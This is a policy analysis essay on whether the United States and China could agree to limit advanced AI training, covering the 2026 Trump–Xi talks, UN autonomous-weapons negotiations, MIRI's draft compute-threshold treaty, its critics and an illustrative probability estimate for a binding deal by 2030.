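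A day later Bessent was more specific, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

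A promise that "any" decision needs a human would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but a promise that covers only the launch of a "major" operation would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Only a written text could show which version the leaders meant, and neither government appears to have published one.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither guardrails nor a military commitment. Governments often leave things out of such summaries, so the omission does not mean that Bessent was wrong, but for now he is the only source for the pledge.

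### Has the new dialogue met?

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month. The conversation in Shenzhen and the September trade meeting could both count as exchanges of views, but neither was the specialised discussion that American officials had asked for in the spring.

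The public record of the September agreement is a few lines in each government's list of results, and the lists differ slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". China called them an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's list does not use it.

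The gaps in the incident channel matter more. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a government to use the channel, or what that government would have to tell the other side. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government could therefore keep quiet about a serious incident without breaking any published rule.

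Some people would call a loose arrangement like this a success. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued in July that the talks should stay a modest exchange of technical advice and not become a negotiation like those on arms control. Analysts at Tsinghua University were less comfortable with the vagueness and warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments acted more in line with their stated aims.

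Countries have also started to cooperate on AI without the United States. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries formed the World Artificial Intelligence Co-operation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Its creation disproves any claim that states could not set up an international body for AI. But it cannot restrain the American companies that build many of the most capable models, so it is weak evidence about whether the main holders of the technology would accept limits.

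### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer discussing weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human. The United Nations talks take place under the conventional weapons treaty, to which governments added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Any participant can block a decision there, as some did when other governments wanted a complete ban on landmines.

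Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should move to another forum, as the landmine campaigners had, because a few military powers could hold up the existing talks indefinitely. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, sounded more hopeful in July 2023, when he called on governments to conclude a legally binding ban by 2026 on weapons that work without human control.

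On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

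Guterres's deadline was therefore much too early. Human Rights Watch was right that the forum would struggle to produce a treaty, but anyone who concluded that it could produce nothing was wrong. The Geneva decision also makes Bessent's account of Shenzhen, given only a day earlier, look less significant. If the United States had firmly accepted the pledge he described, that humans must take part in any military decision, it would have had less reason to resist making it law.

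### How the agreements and predictions score

None of these agreements has yet passed all five tests used for earlier treaties. Most are not treaties, so the second test does not apply to them.

| Test | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Military pledge, November 2026 | UN rules on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | A political statement | Two separate national texts | None published | Not yet |
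| In force | Not a treaty | Not a treaty | Not a treaty | No |
| Main holders joined | The US and China | The US and China | Yes, by Bessent's account | In the talks, but uncommitted |
| Largely obeyed | No known breach, but no checks | Too early to say | Impossible to check | Nothing to obey yet |
| Still standing in December 2026 | Neither side has renounced it | Yes, after ten weeks | Unclear | The talks continue |

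Every prediction below is dated, but only Guterres's came with a deadline for a treaty.

| Prediction | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international safety treaty is "fanciful" (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) | Unrefuted after two and a half years |
| A second round of AI talks will follow (China, August 2024) | Wrong for two years |
| Long-term prospects are "promising" (Fudan University, May 2026) | Too vague to score |
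| Cooperation on frontier AI risks is impossible (unnamed people, in Thorbecke, September 2026) | Wrong about talks, not yet refuted on limits |
| A US–China deal is not "hard" (Altman, September 2026) | Not borne out so far |
| No early agreement on military use (Wagman, September 2026) | Wrong if Bessent's account is accurate |
| Distrust "will scupper" cooperation (The Economist's headline, September 2026) | Wrong about any cooperation, right so far about limits |
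| Big progress at the summit is unlikely (The Economist's summary, September 2026) | Right |
| Concrete joint steps are unlikely (Jiang, September 2026) | Wrong about an incident channel, apparently right about a working group |
| China will refuse a deal that keeps it second (Salib, October 2026) | Untested |
| A binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Guterres, July 2023, also a target) | Wrong |

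Jiang said "unlikely" rather than "never", so one surprise does not show that he judged the odds badly. None of the forecasters in the table gave a probability, so nobody can measure their calibration.

The September forecasts also overlap a great deal. The writers all published within about ten days of one another, most had the same summit in mind, and they had read much the same news. Their errors are therefore closer to one mistake than to several, and are weak evidence of how often people are wrong about AI agreements in general.

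Salib's prediction will stay untested until someone offers China the kind of deal it describes. If China refused a lopsided offer, that would support the prediction, but it would not show that China would also refuse an equal one. Similarly, the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan did not show that it would have refused an equal deal. In AI, the only refusal on record so far is Washington's refusal to slow down while it is ahead, which does not test the prediction.

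Aschenbrenner's forecast has no deadline. A version that could be proved right or wrong might say that by the end of 2030 the United States and China will not both be bound by a published limit on training frontier AI. Similarly, a sceptic about the incident channel could predict that the two governments will not publish a shared definition of "incident" by the end of 2027.

Some evidence will come sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish the military pledge or say more about the guardrails. The experts drafting rules for autonomous weapons have until late 2028 to finish.

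## How far does the historical record apply to advanced AI?

Neither the United States nor China has offered the other a binding limit on AI, so their talks to date are weak evidence about whether such a limit is possible. Past agreements may be a better guide, if the conditions that made them succeed or fail also hold for AI. Some of the favourable conditions do, as only two countries lead the field and they train their best models in data centres too large to hide easily. But AI has more uses than any weapon or chemical that states have limited, it changes faster, and neither government seems to fear AI more than falling behind.

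### How AI compares with the past cases

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether a limit holds, and governments expect AI to have a great deal of military value. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that nuclear weapons serve only military purposes, whereas AI could also improve medicine and clean energy. A government that capped AI might therefore give up medical treatments and export industries, which governments did not have to do when they capped their missiles. This makes agreement less likely. The evidence is fairly strong, because states have mostly kept the weapons they found most useful and given up those they could spare.

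A deal on AI is also harder to reach because nothing can substitute for a more capable model, whereas Du Pont could stop making CFCs because it had other chemicals to sell. A limit on new models would still let everyone keep using existing ones, much as the ban on blinding lasers let armies keep lasers for measuring distance.

Agreement is more likely, at least at first, because few countries lead in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, with other countries further behind. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow also needed only two signatures. But the number of leading countries may not stay small. McNamara expects others to copy AI fairly easily once someone has developed it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get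 the technology and one defection gives the rest a reason to follow.

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI. These companies lobby over the rules and have close ties to many of the experts whom governments consult, which probably makes agreement less likely. However, private companies also made CFCs, and they came to support international limits once they expected the United States to restrict CFCs anyway. AI companies might do the same if they faced strict rules at home, but this is only one precedent, and CFCs were a small part of the economy.

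It is harder to say whether AI would be easy to monitor. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) places it between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biological weapons, which governments can make in ordinary-looking factories. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so the building that houses them is easy to see. But the same chips may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the army, and an inspector who checked what they were running could learn how a country's best laboratory works. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure is what usually prevents arms control. Daley adds that better AI could make the problem worse by helping inspectors deduce more secrets from the records they collect.

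Governments would also have to act unusually quickly. McNamara notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after nuclear weapons appeared. By contrast, Finke reports that one company recently built a leading AI data centre in about four months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why fast progress could also undo an agreement after states have signed it. In the model, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other, but both keep adding computers, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years into the pause, it has far more computers and needs less than six months. The leader then has less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually, one of the countries would rather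 have no agreement than accept the monitoring it requires.

With Gan's numbers, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. The inputs are assumptions, and the model leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn. The dates therefore mean little, but it is plausible that a pause in training becomes harder to keep if both sides go on adding chips. That is a problem for *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

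Shared fear of a disaster could do the most to help countries reach an AI agreement. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspectors, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because they believed a nuclear war would be intolerable. The ozone hole had a similar effect on the CFC talks, even before scientists had proved its cause. The leaders who would have to agree on AI show less sign of such fear. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen in November 2026 and that both were very interested in it, but interest can lead to a race to build it as easily as to a treaty.

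### The case that a treaty could work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

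- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions.

The limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

To enforce the limit, governments would track every new AI chip from the factory and search for existing ones. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to reach the banned level, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating.

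The draft also bans some research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted model built after five years could match one that would have needed more than 200 times as many operations at the start. The research ban would be hard to check because research can be done without large facilities. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

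The MIRI draft cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that such terms are possible, not that they would work. Neither precedent fits very well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the main nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would stop the United States and China from advancing a technology in which they lead. The laser ban did prevent a weapon before armies depended on it, but few governments wanted the weapon much. The INF Treaty is a closer match in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up valuable missiles and let inspectors check that they had done so.

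Detection is another weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that governments could detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, and does not establish the smallest site they could find. A site with that many chips is more than 600 times the draft's limit and could complete a banned training run in little more than a day. Inspectors would therefore have to find the site before the run started, probably by tracking chips or through an informant. *How to Catch a GPU* also warns that legal and commercial obstacles may stop an agreement before technical ones do.

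Even people who want a treaty disagree about where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Most proposals would revise the threshold regularly, and some researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits without a new treaty, but only every few years.

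*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five international arrangements, on nuclear inspections, American and Russian missiles, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive technology. It concludes that inspection powers were vital, and that countries were more willing to join when they got something in return, such as help with peaceful nuclear power or chemistry. For AI, the reward might be access to safe models.

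Their cases also contain warnings. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the international inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. The inspectors could confirm and report the violation, but only governments could punish it. In the export arrangement, where decisions require consensus, critics accused Russia of blocking updates to the list of controlled goods. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because its limits would need frequent changes and either the United States or China could veto any change.

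Wasil and colleagues studied only agreements that exist, so their study can help people design a treaty but cannot show how likely one is. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist yet. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with modest steps to increase openness and trust. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 could be one such step, although neither government has described it that way.

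### The case that a treaty is hopeless

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, put the chance that any treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They expect China to sign and then cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. They note that Germany broke the arms limits in the Versailles treaty after the First World War and nobody stopped it, and that the Soviet Union also had a poor record of compliance. They argue that the United States should instead deny China the best chips, access to those chips over the internet, and the machines that make them.

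The Soviet Union had a mixed record of keeping arms control agreements. It cheated on the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty while Americans watched. Autocracies can therefore keep promises that require sacrifice when others are able to check.

Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody could check compliance with an AI treaty. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected. This is a good argument against a treaty that tries to control how people use AI, but a weaker one against a limit on training, which needs many chips in one place or linked together. Their own policy also depends on knowing who has the chips, which the United States could surely find out more easily with China's help.

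A strong counterargument is that existing controls on AI chips leak badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to rent restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks matter less to a policy of slowing a rival down than to a ban like the one MIRI proposes, which might fail if one secret project succeeded. A treaty with a less ambitious aim could tolerate more cheating.

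Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants a treaty because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. But a freeze that both sides obeyed would keep the United States ahead, which is why Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse one. Cheating is the main way China could gain the advantage that Dodge and Hochberg fear, so their argument again depends on whether inspectors could catch it.

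Their alternative would not last either. They cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will weaken substantially within five to ten years. They see this as a reason to hurry, but it could equally be a reason to negotiate while the United States still has something to trade.

Other sceptics argue that international law cannot bind powerful states. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still built a bomb. These sceptics say the temptation to break an agreement would be even greater with AI, because a government that built superintelligence first might become too powerful for anyone to punish.

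Skeptics are right that no court can force a great power to obey, but arms control has seldom relied on courts. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, states generally keep such agreements because they expect that if they stop complying, others will too. Ukraine had no comparable way to hold Russia to its promise, since it had already handed over its nuclear warheads. North Korea's case is less clear than it looks, because its first nuclear test came 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Membership may have slowed it down, although a poor country might have taken that long anyway.

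The point about temptation is harder to answer. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that no government would race to build something it expected to kill its own people. If one did, others could use force, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. This answer works only if leaders accept that superintelligence would be deadly, and many experts do not. The threat of force is also much less credible against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. A deal between them would have to rely on each side detecting cheating early enough to catch up.

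### An illustrative estimate

Numbers make it easier to compare the strength of these arguments. The following example estimates the probability that, by 31 December 2030, a published agreement limiting the computing power used to train advanced AI will be in force and bind both the United States and China. The estimate is only an illustration, because several of its inputs are guesses.

We can start with a base rate from the nine cases in the historical record in which rival great powers tried to place a first limit on an important military technology. The table counts from the first formal offer, conference or talks.

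| What they tried to limit | Start | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships | 1921 | 1923 |
| Armies and air forces | 1932 | Never |
| Atomic energy | 1946 | Never |
| Nuclear tests | 1958 | 1963, in part |
| Long-range missiles | 1964 | 1972 |
| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1975 |
| Tanks and aircraft in Europe | 1973 | 1992 |
| Medium-range missiles | 1981 | 1988 |
| Chemical weapons | 1984 | 1997 |

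Only the warship limits took effect within about four years, the time left until the end of 2030. With one success in nine cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 18 percent. The result depends on the starting date chosen for each case. Talks on forces in Europe failed for years before new ones began in 1989, and counting from 1989 would add a second success and raise the probability to 27 percent.

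Other reference classes give very different estimates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major agreements with verification outside the nuclear field since the Second World War. Two in about 80 years implies roughly a 10 percent chance of one in any four-year period. By contrast, Wasil and colleagues describe four treaties that cut American and Russian long-range weapons, and three of them entered into force. But that count includes only signed treaties between governments that had already limited the same weapons, so it would greatly overstate the chances of an AI agreement.

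The second step is to adjust the 18 percent for the ways AI differs from the nine cases. The simplest method is to multiply the odds, which start at 2 to 9.

1. *No talks on a limit have begun.* The nine cases start with a formal offer or negotiation on a limit. The United States and China have agreed to discuss risks and to set up a channel for incidents. Trump and Xi also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance reports, and on keeping humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne. But neither government has said that any of this would limit the training of AI. Trump opposes global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. A successor who favoured a limit would take office in January 2029 and have less than two years to get one into force. The middle estimate divides the odds by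 four.
2. *AI has great commercial value, and private companies own it.* The nine cases already include technologies with great military value, so this adjustment covers only the commercial side. The middle estimate halves the odds.
3. *Monitoring could be easier or harder.* Large data centres are visible, but they have many uses. The middle estimate leaves the odds alone.
4. *A frightening event could change minds.* AI is advancing quickly, and four years is long enough for a serious accident. The middle estimate doubles the odds.

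The estimate includes no adjustment for the number of countries, because most of the nine attempts also depended on a few powers. The table shows the chance after each step, with the multiplier in brackets.

| | Gloomy | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| No talks on a limit yet | 2% (× 1/10) | 5% (× 1/4) | 10% (× 1/2) |
| Commercial value | 0.6% (× 1/4) | 3% (× 1/2) | 10% (× 1) |
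| Monitoring | 0.3% (× 1/2) | 3% (× 1) | 14% (× 1.5) |
| Frightening event | 0.3% (× 1) | 5% (× 2) | 33% (× 3) |

The optimistic estimate is more than a hundred times the pessimistic one, although both start from the same historical record. Dodge and Hochberg's "essentially zero" is close to the pessimistic estimate. Someone who expects an alarming accident and good monitoring could defend 33 percent. The record is consistent with both views, so an estimate of 5 percent should come with its assumptions.

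The adjustments also affect one another. A disaster that frightened both governments would probably start talks and weaken the companies' opposition, so it could much more than double the chance. If formal talks on a limit opened soon, the first adjustment would no longer apply and the middle estimate would return to 18 percent.

An agreement could also satisfy the claim without achieving much, for instance by setting a limit higher than anyone planned to go. A limit that slows AI development is therefore less likely than an agreement that satisfies the claim. A looser deal is more likely than either, such as the one Daley describes, in which each country would declare its largest training runs in advance but could still carry them out. That would reduce the risk of a nasty surprise, but it would not count as a limit here.

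### What a small chance is worth

Whether a 5 percent chance of an agreement justifies effort depends on how much the effort would raise that chance, how much good the agreement would do and the resources the effort would require. Campaigning for a deal achieves nothing if the chance is 10 percent whatever anyone does, but it might be very worthwhile if it could raise the chance from 1 to 2 percent.

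Suppose there is a 10 percent risk that AI kills everyone, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts find plausible. Suppose also that an agreement would halve the risk, and that a diplomatic campaign would raise the chance of an agreement from 5 to 6 percent. The campaign would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percent of 5 percentage points, or one in 2,000. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 4 million lives on average. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, it would save 4,000, which could still justify a team of diplomats. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would have to subtract the lives lost because the agreement delayed those cures, and they could outnumber the lives saved.

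A 5 percent chance of success may justify working towards an agreement, but it is too low to rely on. A government that stopped AI development alone, hoping its rival would do the same, could soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. Gan's model gives 12 months, because a follower that learns from the leader's work progresses more slowly once the leader stops.

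A signed agreement can also fail, and may do more harm if a government has come to depend on it. After the United States had given up its biological weapons, it took defectors to expose the Soviet Union's cheating, as Wasil and colleagues note. Governments might have much less time to recover if an AI agreement failed. Finke recommends that any country leaving an agreement give at least four months' notice, roughly the time one company took to build a leading data centre. Other countries could respond in that time only if they had kept the necessary staff and equipment.

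Some preparations would be useful with or without a treaty, including research on making AI safe, better security at laboratories and ways to check how chips are being used. Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts start testing monitoring methods before their governments agree on any limits. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing monitoring methods that later became part of the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Dodge and Hochberg oppose any treaty, but better ways to track chips would also help with their complaint that restricted chips keep reaching China.
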